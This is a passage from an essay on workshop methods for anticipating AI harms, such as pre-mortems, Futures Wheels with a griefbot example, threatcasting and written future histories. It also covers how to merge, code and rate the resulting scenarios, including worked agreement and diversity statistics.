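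The Savannah River records are broader but less controlled. EFCOG looked at 39 pre-mortems, which identified 1,232 risks in total. Sessions found an average of 32 risks in about three hours, with a range of 11 to 60. In the projects that went on to compile an official risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from the pre-mortem. Teams found the other 112 later, when they reviewed the project activity by activity with guide lists. The proportion of serious risks was about the same for both sources.

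EFCOG concluded that pre-mortems elicit risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but it didn't time any other technique on the same projects. The 74% figure also partly reflects the order of the steps. The pre-mortem came first and collected the obvious risks, so the later review could add only what was left. A team that began with the guide lists might have credited most of the risks on its register to those instead. The more reliable finding is that experienced teams missed about a quarter of the eventual register in the pre-mortem. EFCOG says that an early pre-mortem will never capture every risk.

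### Pre-mortems on AI risk

Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of a pre-mortem on AI risk with experts. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends that organisations use pre-mortems to prepare for worst cases in their use of AI, and likens them to the wargames that US defence and intelligence agencies already run. Harvard Gazette uses the term "pre-mortem" for a paper by Casper and colleagues on how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might come about. Casper expects most of the danger to come from poorly safeguarded commercial models and from models whose weights anyone can download. The paper is a written analysis by researchers, so it doesn't show how a group responds when a facilitator tells them that a disaster has happened.

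The closest thing to an expert exercise is a pilot workshop described in *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026). Groups first named AI capabilities that would be valuable for biosurveillance (watching for disease outbreaks), then looked for ways to misuse them, and finally for ways to prevent the misuse. The organisers found that groups engaged more fully with the misuse stage when they knew beforehand that a prevention stage would follow. Participants considered what might go wrong, whereas in a pre-mortem they would explain a disaster that had already happened. Both methods address people's reluctance to criticise. A facilitator could easily combine Klein's way of making criticism safe, which is to declare that the failure has already happened, with the workshop's, which is to promise that nobody will use the criticism to reject the idea.

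How well the findings of the other studies carry over depends on who takes part. The certainty effect should work on anyone, since the people explaining events in the 1989 study had no project to defend. The gain in candour should be larger inside a company, because the people who spoke up in Klein's stories had bosses, budgets and colleagues to worry about. The strangers in the Salieri sessions had no career at the company behind Salieri and little reason to keep quiet about its faults, but they also knew none of its secrets. An AI developer that runs a pre-mortem with its own staff might hear about a skipped test that outside experts could only guess at.

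Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared the reasons that students and GPT-4 gave for the same plan's failure. They present this as a first step towards deciding where a language model could help. A qualitative comparison like this can show whether the two sets of reasons are alike, but not which set would do more to prevent the failure.

A model doesn't risk offending a boss, so it can readily suggest that a project failed because the chief executive lost interest. But it lacks the participants' private knowledge, and couldn't have learned from a project plan about the shortcut that Klein's developers were keeping to themselves. Klein also claims that taking part makes people less reckless about a project they have invested in and helps them notice early signs of trouble once it is under way. It is an open question whether people get these benefits from reading a model's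 list of failures. The experiments on confidence don't answer it, because their participants thought up the reasons themselves.

There is still a case for using a model alongside the experts, since it costs little and can fill in the dull causes that they don't bother to write down. It is safer to use the model last. If people read its list before they start writing, they may fix on the same causes, as the umbrella groups seem to have done with Google. The facilitator can instead read the list out at the end of the round, as though it came from one more participant, after people have written down what only they know.

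## Futures Wheels, threatcasting and written stories

A pre-mortem covers only the failure that the facilitator announces. Groups that want to find unfamiliar harms can instead start from a plausible change and ask what it could lead to.

### Futures Wheels

Jerome Glenn invented the Futures Wheel in 1971 as a student at the Antioch Graduate School of Education. In *The Futures Wheel* (2021), he calls it a kind of structured brainstorming that needs only paper, a pen and some imagination. Researchers now apply it to AI; for instance, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia used it with their teams of chatbot users in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (2026).

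*The Futures Wheel* (Bengston, 2015) gives instructions for people who manage forests and other natural resources. Before the session, the organisers describe the change in a page or less, with enough detail for a non-expert to follow. A facilitator then writes the change in the middle of a large sheet and asks a group of four to six people, "If this occurs, then what might happen next?" Participants answer in turn, and each answer must follow from the change with no other event in between. The facilitator keeps discussion short and welcomes unlikely answers as well as likely ones. These answers form the first ring. The group asks the same question about each of them to make a second ring, then repeats the step to make a third. Bengston advises stopping there because later consequences become too tenuous.

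The group should finish each ring before starting the next. Bengston warns that people who follow one idea straight to the third ring fall into linear thinking and produce poorer insights. The first chain probably takes up everyone's attention, the same fixation seen in brainstorming groups.

For an AI example, take a griefbot, a digital avatar that imitates a dead relative by drawing on their old messages. It was one of four products in a study by Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. The following wheel is invented. The facilitator writes "One in ten bereaved families uses a griefbot" in the middle, and the group offers five first-order consequences:

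- Some people talk to a dead parent or partner every day.
- Griefbots express opinions that the dead person never held.
- Companies store the private messages of people who can no longer consent.
- Funeral directors sell griefbots along with the funeral.
- Families quarrel over whether to make one.

The group then finds three consequences of each, and two consequences of each of those. The branch that starts from the invented opinions might look like this:

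- A widow follows her griefbot's advice about money.
  - She loses her savings and is too embarrassed to tell her children.
  - Fraudsters learn to plant investment tips in griefbots.
- A son quotes the griefbot in a dispute over his mother's will.
  - A judge has to decide whether the transcript is evidence of her wishes.
  - Solicitors advise clients to forbid griefbots in their wills.
- Grandchildren learn family stories that never happened.
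  - Relatives stop trusting one another's memories.
  - People record more of their lives so that their own griefbots will be accurate.

With all five branches complete, the wheel has 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 notes, and each of the 30 notes in the outer ring ends a three-step chain. Real wheels can grow faster than this. Bengston says that a complete wheel typically has about five notes for each note in the previous ring, and he describes a real one, on the trend for northern forests to grow uniformly old, that came close to that pattern.

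| Wheel | First ring | Second ring | Third ring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griefbot example | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Five notes from each note, starting with 5 | 5 | 25 | 125 | 155 |
| Ageing forests | 5 | 26 | 122 | 153 |
| Five notes from each note, starting with 15 | 15 | 75 | 375 | 465 |

Narrow changes tend to produce about five first-order consequences, while broad ones can produce 15 to 20 or more. This is why Bengston recommends Futures Wheels for relatively narrow, well-defined changes. A wheel with "AI transforms the economy" in the middle would probably be too big to analyse.

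Even a good chain from the wheel lacks most parts of a risk scenario. To complete the widow's chain, someone would have to add that her husband had always handled the money and that his old messages praised a friend's property scheme. They would also have to add two safeguards that failed. The company warned her that the replies were invented, but only once, on the day she signed up. Her bank phoned about the transfer, and she said her husband had recommended it. Asking "what happens next?" doesn't lead a group to these safeguards, so the facilitator has to ask about them, as in a pre-mortem.

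Groups also have to decide how strict to be about what goes on the wheel. Glenn says they can list consequences quickly and edit them later, or enter a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible. Peter Wagschal, who called the stricter version the "rule of unanimity", argued that without it groups soon reach conclusions too speculative to be useful. Govers and colleagues applied the rule to the first ring in their chatbot workshops. However, the rule can also exclude sound ideas. In a group of six, if each of the other five members independently had a one in five chance of rejecting a sound but unfamiliar idea, it would survive with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Editing later keeps the idea on the sheet long enough for the person who suggested it to defend it.

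Glenn advises the facilitator to have the group forget the central change once it starts on the second ring. This lets people consider a wider range of consequences, but by the third ring they may have reached a harm that has little to do with AI. Fröhling and colleagues instead linked each third-round question back to the product. Even so, one of the specialists who reviewed risks that language models had generated this way doubted that "a collapse of social cohesion" could be traced to griefbots.

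Glenn also warns that a group may mistake correlations for causes, that the wheel blurs how soon or how probable each consequence is, and that people may take the possible consequences for a forecast. If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, a third-ring event would have about a 34% chance of happening by that route, yet it would look as certain on the wheel as an event in the first ring.

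A group that notices a loop can draw it on a Futures Wheel with an arrow, whereas a fault tree has no place for it. In Glenn's example, more highways bring more drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more highways. In the griefbot wheel, people who record more of their lives make better griefbots possible, which leads back to the middle of the wheel. Contradictions can also be useful. A wheel about software at the US National Security Agency had both "more control" and "less control" among its second-order consequences, and Glenn took this as a sign that the outcome depended on how managers reacted.

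### Empathy Mapping

Empathy Mapping keeps a group focused on one person, whereas a Futures Wheel can take it from one product to courts and markets in three rounds. Govers and colleagues had each group fill in six boxes in a fixed order: what the person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. "Sees" covers news and discussion of the product, and "hears" covers what friends, family and the media say. Participants then sorted their notes and suggested mitigations, as in the other workshops.

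Each group did this for two characters, one its members could easily relate to and one they couldn't. The researchers supplied four characters who differed in age, job and gender, and groups could change them or make up their own.

For the griefbot, a group might choose Harold, a 74-year-old retired bus driver whose wife has died. He sees an advertisement in the funeral director's window. He says to his daughter that a griefbot is no different from a photo album. He does the crossword with it every morning. He hears a neighbour call it morbid, so he stops mentioning it. He thinks his wife would be hurt if he skipped a day, and he feels panic when he gets a message that the subscription price is about to double.

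The risk is that Harold loses his wife a second time when he can't pay, and nobody notices because he has stopped talking about it. The group could have found the price rise with a Futures Wheel, but would have been less likely to find the neighbour's remark, which is why no one steps in. Two specialists whom Fröhling and colleagues interviewed about an AI toy raised a similar harm, the grief of the many people attached to a commercial toy when its maker discontinues it.

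The method's weakness is that the group may know very little about the person. Designers use the boxes to organise what they have learned about real users, but a group with no interviews to draw on has to guess what a retired bus driver is like, and its guesses will be worst for the person it finds hardest to relate to. The obvious remedy is to invite someone like Harold. The choice of person also limits what the group can find, since a map of Harold won't show what his late wife's sister thinks about a company keeping her letters.

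### Threatcasting

Threatcasting combines one person's point of view with a longer chain of events. Researchers at Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point use it to plan for threats about ten years away. Vanatta and Johnson (2018) explain the procedure in *Threatcasting* through a 2017 session in which 47 people from government, the military, companies, non-profits and universities considered AI and other defence problems. Govers and colleagues thought about using threatcasting in their own workshops but rejected it as too context-specific.

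A session usually lasts one or two days, and participants stay in the same group of three or four throughout. Most of them should know how to disrupt a threat or recover from one, but the organisers add some outsiders and younger people. The organisers choose a ten-year horizon because it outlasts most political administrations and participants' current bosses and projects, so participants can set aside their loyalties to these. It is also near enough to keep them from drifting into pure science fiction. This horizon may suit armies better than AI companies, because a company that replaces its model every few months would struggle to say which product a story set ten years ahead was about.

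The process has four phases. Before the session, the organisers ask senior people what worries them most and use the answers to pick a few themes. Experts then record 10- to 15-minute talks on those themes.

In the first phase, research synthesis, participants watch the talks and fill in a workbook in their small groups. For each important point, they write down what it could lead to, whether that is good or bad, and what "we" should do about it. "We" can mean anyone from the group to all of humanity. All the participants then share their answers and make a numbered list of points for each talk. In 2017, the lists for six talks contained 90 points in total.

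In the second phase, forecasting, each group rolls dice to pick points from the lists and has to build a future in which all of them hold. Vanatta and Johnson use dice so that people can't select only the points that fit the future they already expect. Taking one point from each of the 2017 lists gives about 9.4 million possible combinations (19 × 15 × 10 × 15 × 11 × 20). The group then invents a person who lives in that future, with a family, a home, a job and a normal day, and gives that person a problem.

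One group in 2017 drew points that included an unregulated race to build the first "super-AI", growing danger for people with security clearances, and a society of separatists who reject digital life. The group's character, Gill, is a technology billionaire working with American researchers on an AI to make a city's electricity distribution more efficient. His childhood friend, the president of a university in a small, wealthy Middle Eastern country, persuades him to move the team there by promising generous government support. The AI comes online in 2027, and the team soon learns that the host nation is using it too.

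The group then retells the event from the adversary's side, working out what obstacles the adversary would face and what technology, training and support they would need. Moderators go from group to group, challenging assumptions and asking whether each step is plausible.

Vanatta and Johnson have participants write about one person because a story requires more detail and keeps their attention on how people are affected. On a sticky note, a group could write only "a foreign state obtains sensitive AI". With Gill as the main character, it has to explain why he would move, and its answer is an old friendship and a great deal of money. These preconditions suggest where to add safeguards, such as a review of who funds the university before the team signs anything.

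The third phase is backcasting, or working backwards from the imagined future to the present. Vanatta and Johnson (2020), in *Threatcasting in a Military Setting*, distinguish between gates and flags. A gate is an action that defenders control and that could disrupt the threat, limit the damage or help people recover. A flag is an event that they can't control but should watch for because it makes that future more likely and can't be undone. For Gill, a gate might be a rule that such projects need a licence to move abroad, and a flag might be a small state building one of the world's largest computing centres. Participants place both on a ten-year timeline starting today. In the final phase, analysis, the moderators look for patterns across the groups' workbooks and stories, and write a report.

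Backcasting produces a list of dated actions and warning signs, which a wheel doesn't. However, threatcasting produces far fewer scenarios. Forty-seven people in groups of three or four make 12 to 15 groups, so one round produces at most 15 stories. Nearly all the raw material also comes from the talks. If no speaker mentions a harm, a group has to think of it unprompted, after hours spent on other subjects. Seeing events from an adversary's side is useful for theft and sabotage, but less so for cases like the widow with the griefbot, who loses her savings without anyone having planned it.

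Vanatta and Johnson support the method with case studies, including one on Cisco's supply chain and one with military logistics officers. These show that organisations can carry out the procedure and get recommendations from it, but not whether the same people would have found more threats, or better ones, by spending the two days on something else.

### Written histories of the future

Threatcasting groups usually end the forecasting phase with a detailed story outline. Some AI workshops have asked each participant to write a whole history of the coming years.

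In June 2021 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop to write "vignettes", or plausible future histories centred on AI. In *Vignettes Workshop* (2021), the organisers, Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo, asked participants to write a history, criticise the parts of one another's that seemed implausible, revise their own, and repeat. Participants didn't need literary talent or even realistic views, because the aim was to write down what they had and improve it. Anyone who preferred not to write could just criticise.

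The workshop relies on this criticism. One sample question is "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Another is why and how twenty nations in a writer's story came to promise one another not to build AI agents. To answer either, the writer has to explain the steps between events, much as with the question about failed safeguards on a wheel.

A scenario forecasting workshop in 2024 followed a stricter plan. Each participant first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to the arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Participants then reviewed and revised the scenarios in groups of three, and ended with open discussion and further revision. Reviewers imagined that a scenario had come true up to a given stage, then estimated when superintelligence would arrive, the chance that humans would lose power to AI, and the chance of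 a good outcome.

These questions help identify which parts of a story matter. Suppose a reviewer expects superintelligence in 2040. Seeing the first two stages come true wouldn't change that forecast, but seeing the third would move it to 2031. The group should then spend its time on the third stage.

Nearly all of the 23 people who returned the feedback form said the workshop was a good use of their time, and participants generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. One organiser thought the main benefit was getting people to do something they already wanted to do. The preference for writing fits the experiments on silent writing, but it is weaker evidence because it is only about what people liked. Rietzschel's talking groups also liked choices that were no better. A later version for a student group alternated silent writing with small-group discussion over four hours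 and dropped the probability questions, which its organisers thought was an improvement.

A written history comes closest of these products to a full chain of events, but it makes a poor list of risks. Each participant writes one, usually the future they think most likely, so a harm with a 2% chance will rarely appear even though it belongs on a risk list. An organiser can correct for this by asking each person for a second history that they consider unlikely but can't rule out.

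### How common such methods are

Scenario methods have become much more common in computing research. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library and, out of 555 records, found 59 full papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. The number of papers averaged two a year from 2015 to 2020, then rose to 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect growth in computing research, but AI clearly accounts for part of it. Of the 59 papers, 21 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

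Only ten of the 59 papers mainly aimed to anticipate threats and risks, as a risk workshop does. More often, the researchers wanted to learn what people needed from a technology or to help marginalised groups imagine their own futures. Twenty of the papers generated scenarios in workshops. These counts leave out futures studies and the social sciences, where scenario methods are older, and short papers, where early work on risk might appear.

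Barnett and colleagues recorded who evaluated the scenarios but don't report how often evaluation took place overall. In three papers, the researchers wrote and evaluated the scenarios themselves, with no outside participants. In 12 of the 17 papers where participants helped create the scenarios without having equal authority, the creators also evaluated them. Evaluation often meant asking people what they thought of a future or whether they would want it. Those questions suit a designer, but a risk assessor needs to know whether the chain of events could happen and what the set of scenarios leaves out. Barnett and colleagues also don't report how many studies compared a scenario with later events.

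### Dramatic stories and likely ones

Storytelling might lead groups to favour dramatic harms over likely ones. Vanatta and Johnson say that a story needs certain ingredients to be engaging enough for readers to suspend disbelief, but in a risk assessment somebody should stay sceptical. Glenn and Bengston both warn that people may read a wheel's possible consequences as predictions, and a story with named characters probably makes that mistake easier. Adding detail can make a story feel more believable, even though it makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written.

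Defenders of detailed stories can reply that detail exposes gaps. "Twenty nations agree not to build AI agents" sounds reasonable until the writer has to say who proposed the agreement, how the nations check on one another, and what happens to one that cheats. A writer who can't answer has found a fault in the scenario before an estimator has to assign it a number. A vague scenario such as "a collapse of social cohesion" is hard to test because it has no intermediate steps to question. In one of the studies that Barnett and colleagues reviewed, a participant said that clients hated how abstract existing AI ethics tools were and welcomed a process based on specific scenarios.

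The reply is convincing about whether a story holds together, but it doesn't address which stories people choose to write. Gill's story has a billionaire, a foreign government and a betrayal. In a duller story, a contractor copies the same software to an unsecured server and nobody notices for a year. That may be the more common way to lose control of an AI system, but few groups would choose to spend a day on it. Dice help a little by taking some of the choice away from the group, although the points on the lists still come from talks about whatever worries senior people. An organiser could go further and tell half the groups that nobody in their story may intend any harm.

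Groups can also test each detail by removing it and asking whether the next event still follows. Gill's childhood friend should stay in, because the team has less reason to move without him. His fortune probably doesn't matter, since generous government funding would tempt a team of ordinary academics at least as much.

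## From notes to a rated list of scenarios

After a workshop, the organiser has a board of sticky notes, perhaps a recording and, if it was a threatcasting session, a dozen or so stories. Someone then has to decide what counts as one scenario, which entries repeat each other, how to group them and which deserve attention. Participants rarely see this stage, although it can change the result as much as the session did. *Thinking Like a Futurist*, a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University (Brown, 2021), quotes the threatcasting developer Brian David Johnson as saying that for years clients never cared how he got from raw stories to findings, and that people only started asking once he moved to a university.

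### One note, one chain of events

A sticky note holds only what somebody had time to write. If the discussion was recorded, the analyst can recover the preconditions and failed safeguards from the recording, but otherwise has to guess or ask. Threatcasting workbooks have a similar problem. Groups answer printed questions in short phrases, and Brown points out that these stop making sense when they are separated from the questions. An analyst can paste the answers together with keywords showing which question each belongs to, or rewrite them as a short story that keeps as many of the participants' own words as possible. The story is easier to read, but the analyst may fill gaps without noticing. Putting every addition in brackets would let the group check them later.

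Some notes need splitting. "People tell the griefbot everything and then the company sells it or goes bust" contains two scenarios, because selling private messages and going bankrupt harm people in different ways. A note that just reads "loneliness" can't be turned into a scenario until someone finds out what the writer meant.

### When two notes are the same scenario

Suppose a workshop on griefbots leaves these eight notes:

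1. A widow follows the griefbot's advice about money and loses her savings.
2. A fraudster plants an investment tip in a griefbot, and a widower loses his savings.
3. A son uses the griefbot's opinions to contest his mother's will.
4. The subscription price doubles, and a widower who can't pay loses his wife a second time.
5. The company goes bankrupt, and its users lose their griefbots overnight.
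6. A widower talks to the griefbot every evening and stops seeing his friends.
7. A teenager talks to her father's griefbot every evening and stops seeing her friends.
8. Hackers publish a dead woman's private messages.

The number of scenarios depends on the rule for merging.

| Merge two notes if they have | Notes that merge | Scenarios left |
|---|---|---|
| the same cause and the same harm | 6 and 7 | 7 |
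| the same harm, whatever the cause | 1 and 2; 4 and 5; 6 and 7 | 5 |
| the same remedy | 1, 2 and 3; 4 and 5; 6 and 7 | 4 |

Under the last rule, a griefbot that refuses to discuss money or inheritance addresses notes 1 to 3, and a right to keep a working copy addresses notes 4 and 5. A developer may prefer that list because each entry is a task. Someone estimating probabilities needs the longest list, because a bankruptcy and a price rise aren't equally likely. None of the rules is wrong, but scenario counts are comparable only between teams whose notes were merged under the same rule. Anyone comparing teams or methods should choose the rule in advance and not tell the person merging the notes which team wrote each one.

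Software can apply a merging rule to thousands of notes. It usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and merges two texts when the similarity of their embeddings passes a threshold. Zhou and colleagues used a similarity threshold to remove duplicate roles, such as two names for the same kind of regulator, when they built their simulated groups.

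Even with a fixed similarity threshold, the number of notes left after merging can depend on the order in which the program reads them. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, and note A has a similarity of 0.84 to B, B has 0.83 to C, and A has 0.70 to C. If the program reads A first, it merges B into A but keeps C separate, leaving two notes. If it reads B first, it merges both A and C into B, leaving one. Similarity scores also reflect wording and topic more than causes, so "the griefbot encourages a user to see a doctor" and "the griefbot discourages a user from seeing a doctor" may well score as near-duplicates.

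For this reason, Zhou and colleagues had people make the final decision when matching risks from workshops with risks from language models. For each of 244 workshop risks, software proposed the five most similar model-generated risks, and the researchers checked over a thousand pairs by hand. They accepted a match for 108 of the 244 (44%). That share may be slightly low, because they would not have seen a true match that the software ranked below fifth. They then evaluated the model-generated lists on the matched risks, which apparently left out any risk that a model had produced but no practitioner had thought of.

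### Sorting scenarios into themes

Coding here means attaching short labels to pieces of text so that an analyst can group them. In inductive coding, the analyst reads the notes first and then writes labels based on them. Notes 4 and 5 might suggest the label "a company can take the dead away again", which nobody would have written on a form beforehand.

A fixed scheme sets the labels before participants write their notes. A common one sorts everything into political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal. The note about the contested will goes under legal, and perhaps social too. The scheme's main benefit is that it shows which categories have no notes. None of the eight notes is political or environmental, so the organiser might ask the group about a party that campaigns with a dead leader's griefbot. However, the scheme can reveal gaps only in its own categories, and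 the social category isn't very informative because nearly every harm to a person fits under it.

Analysts can combine a fixed scheme with automatic grouping, as *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) did in a study of risks that chatbot users reported. The software turned each risk description into an embedding, compressed it, and assigned it to the nearest of a set number of clusters. The authors then discussed the resulting themes until they agreed. Analysts have to choose the number of clusters, and software set to find ten will return ten even if the risks fall naturally into four groups or forty.

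### How much depends on the analyst

Brown, a US Army officer who had trained under Johnson, set out to describe what happens after a threatcasting workshop, a stage that published accounts had covered in a sentence or two. Johnson's procedure has three rounds, in which analysts summarise each story, then look for patterns across the stories ("finding meaning"), and finally look for what is new ("finding novelty").

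In one case study, three analysts inductively coded 44 stories from a February 2020 workshop on cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. Brown labelled actions first, then warning signs and points where defenders could act, then broader concepts. One of Brown's labels was "tipping the chain of attack", for stories where damage in one area, such as a contaminated fishery, spreads to food supplies and public order. Johnson read the same stories and settled on "destabilization". The team discussed the difference and agreed on a codebook with three main entries, one of them digital weapons of mass destabilisation. It generally dropped ideas that appeared in only one or two stories unless they were critical or unique enough to need attention, and it judged that none were.

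This is a sensible way to write a report, but a list of risks should keep the ideas that turn up only once.

The other case study, on extremism in the United States, used a fixed scheme that combined seven types of life story (such as redemption or a struggle for control over one's life) with sixteen risk factors for radicalisation. Three analysts filtered 122 stories from five earlier workshops down to 40, added 12 new ones, agreed on definitions, and then coded the stories separately. They reached about 96% agreement after recalibrating a couple of outlying stories.

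That figure was measured after discussion, so it doesn't show how far the analysts would have agreed on their own. Percentages also look high when they count labels that both coders left out as agreement. If two coders each apply four of sixteen risk factors to a story and share three, they agree on 14 of the 16 decisions, or 88%. But they share only three of the five labels that at least one of them used, or 60%.

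The analysts began to disagree when they moved from labelling the stories to interpreting them. Their most striking finding was "normative extremism", meaning attacks on shared norms that may involve no violence. It came from a conversation between two of them about an underdeveloped part of the draft. They spoke in early 2021, just after rioters stormed the US Capitol, and one of them had a diagram from an Australian foundation to hand. Brown writes that the data did not directly reveal the idea. A different team, or the same team six months earlier, would probably not have found it.

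Brown at first expected any analyst using the same stories and procedure to reach roughly the same findings, and was bothered for some time by not reaching Johnson's. The dissertation treats analysts' backgrounds and biases as a feature of the method. That is reasonable if the aim is to give a client a fresh idea. But if two analysts can draw different threats from one set of stories, a reader can't tell whether a finding reflects the 60 participants or the three people who read their workbooks. The case studies don't show how large this effect is, because nobody gave the full set of stories to a second, separate team. An organiser could test this with little effort by giving a second team a sample of ten stories.

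### Language models as coders

A language model can sort a few hundred notes in minutes. Govers and colleagues found that workshop teams readily used an assistant that clustered their notes, but their use of it doesn't show that the clusters were right.

Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested the sorting itself in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five language models applied a scheme of 72 labels to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of labels two coders shared by the number either had used, the same calculation as the 60% above. The average overlap was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model.

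The researchers showed pairs of label sets to an education expert who didn't know where they came from. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the expert had a clear preference, the expert preferred the person's labels 265 times and the model's 250 times. This suggests that the usual conclusion, that the models coded badly, would be wrong. For some labels, the human coders agreed well with one another, but the expert still preferred the models' reading because the people had all applied the label too narrowly.

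The models varied widely around the average. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of clear cases, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 37%. GPT-4o left 41% of messages unlabelled, compared with 2% for the human coders. When the researchers ran four of the models a second time with identical settings, the share of messages that got exactly the same labels ranged from 71% to 99%, depending on the model.

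Models did best on labels that are clear from the wording, such as grading, and worst where a coder has to infer an unstated purpose. Workshop notes often leave such things unstated. "Bank phoned, she said he'd recommended it" describes a failed safeguard without saying so. A model can therefore probably sort notes by topic, but a person should decide which part of the chain each note describes. Liu and colleagues used one expert and one set of teachers' messages, and they tested labelling but not merging. Since merging determines the final count, an analyst who lets a model do it should check by hand a sample of the pairs it merged and the pairs it left separate.

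### What raters score

Once the list exists, people who weren't in the workshop usually rate the scenarios on it. Six ratings are common, though their names vary slightly between studies.

| Rating | What the rater judges | A griefbot scenario that would score low |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could this happen with this product at all? | The griefbot reveals a bank password that the dead man never wrote down |
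| Likelihood | How probable is it in real use? | A court appoints a griefbot as executor of a will |
| Severity | How bad is the harm if it happens? | The griefbot forgets a birthday |
| Novelty | Would the rater have thought of it? | Hackers steal customer data |
| Specificity | Does it depend on this product? | The company's servers crash |
| Usefulness | Could someone act on it? | Society changes its attitude to death |

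Rating scales vary. For severity, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses six fixed levels, while *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had experts spread 100 points over five levels to express uncertainty. Researchers often stretch scales to a common length before comparing them, which can mislead. For example, stretching a three-point novelty scale to five points doubles every gap, so a half-point gain in the published figures is a quarter-point on the scale that raters used.

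Plausibility is easy to confuse with likelihood, but a scenario is plausible if there is a workable route from cause to harm, even if events will seldom take it. Plausibility can also conflict with novelty, because people find an event believable partly when they have heard of something like it, which makes it seem less original. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) reports that workers scored scenarios about workplace AI agents at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. A language model rating the same kind of scenario gave 4.81 and 1.80. The paper suggests that the model recognised patterns from the vast amount of text it had seen. This would mean that the workers and the model both judged scenarios against what they had already encountered, and that the model had more to compare them with.

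A novelty score therefore depends partly on who gives it. Zhou and colleagues list unhealthy over-reliance on a chatbot among the risks with a top novelty score, although they note that earlier research had documented this harm. An organiser who wants to know whether a scenario is new to the field should search published lists of risks rather than ask five people whether it surprises them.

Averaging all six ratings hides this conflict. A scenario rated 5 for plausibility and 1 for novelty gets the same average as one rated 3 for both, though experts could have named the first without a workshop. It is better to rank the scenarios separately on each rating and look at the top of each ranking. Keeping the individual scores also helps, because they show where raters disagree. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 have the same average, but the scenario with the split scores is more worth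 discussing.

### Whether the raters agree

Kendall's W measures how similarly several raters order the same items. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three raters rank four scenarios from most severe (1) to least severe (4):

| Scenario | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted investment tip | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Contested will | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Price doubles | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
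| Published messages | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5. Squaring each total's distance from 7.5 and adding the results gives 12.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 35. With perfect agreement the totals would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the same sum would be 45. W is the ratio, 35/45, or about 0.78. In general, for m raters, n items and a sum of squares S,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

With five raters per item, Govers and colleagues report a W of 0.71 overall and values from 0.69 to 0.85 across the ratings. This is fairly strong agreement, but weaker than it looks, because five people ranking at random would average a W of 0.2. For five raters, a W of 0.71 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.64 between any two of them.

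W depends on the order in which raters rank the scenarios, not on how high they score them. If one rater scores three scenarios 1, 2 and 3 for severity and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, W is 1 because the order is identical. But the first rater thinks the worst scenario is moderately severe, while the second thinks it is catastrophic.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, picks this up. It compares the disagreement within each item with the disagreement that would be expected if the scores were shuffled among the items:

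alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

For scores like these, alpha measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores. The two raters differ by 2 on every scenario, so the observed disagreement is 4. The six scores (1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5) make 15 possible pairs, whose squared differences also average 4. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/4 = 0, which means the raters agree no better than chance. Krippendorff advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. Alpha also works for theme labels and when some ratings are missing, so it suits a long list that no single rater finishes.

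Neither measure tests whether the raters are right. Five engineers may all agree that a scenario about a recently widowed user is far-fetched because none of them has met such a user.

### How varied the list is

Most of the scenarios in a long list may still fall into a few categories. The Shannon index measures how evenly scenarios are spread over categories. If p is the share of scenarios in a category, the index is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the categories. For 20 scenarios in three categories, with counts of 10, 5 and 5, the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the index is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. The highest possible value for three categories is log₂(3), about 1.585. Dividing 1.5 by this maximum gives a normalised score of about 0.95, where 1 means a perfectly even spread.

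The score depends on the categories used. If those 20 scenarios had been sorted with the six-part scheme and three categories had been left empty, the divisor would be log₂(6), about 2.585, and the score would fall to 0.58. The index also does not account for the length of the list, since three scenarios in three different categories score 1. It is useful for little besides comparing lists of similar length that the same people have sorted with the same scheme.

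### How much the list has missed

Organisers who run several sessions can plot a saturation curve, which shows the running total of distinct scenarios after each session. Suppose six workshops on the same product add 27, 14, 8, 5, 3 and 2 new scenarios. The total rises from 27 to 41, 49, 54, 57 and 59, and the flattening suggests that a seventh workshop would add one or two. An unusually productive session bends the curve wherever it falls, so analysts should average the curves from different orderings of the sessions.

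A flat curve means that these people, with this prompt, have little more to say. In the weapons workshop that Brown analysed, held in February 2020 as news of a new illness was spreading, 11 of the 15 stories in the opening round involved engineered viruses or other biological threats. The moderators then asked for other kinds of weapon, and the next round produced nuclear, radiological and explosive threats. An organiser looking only at the opening round might have thought that the topic was nearly exhausted.

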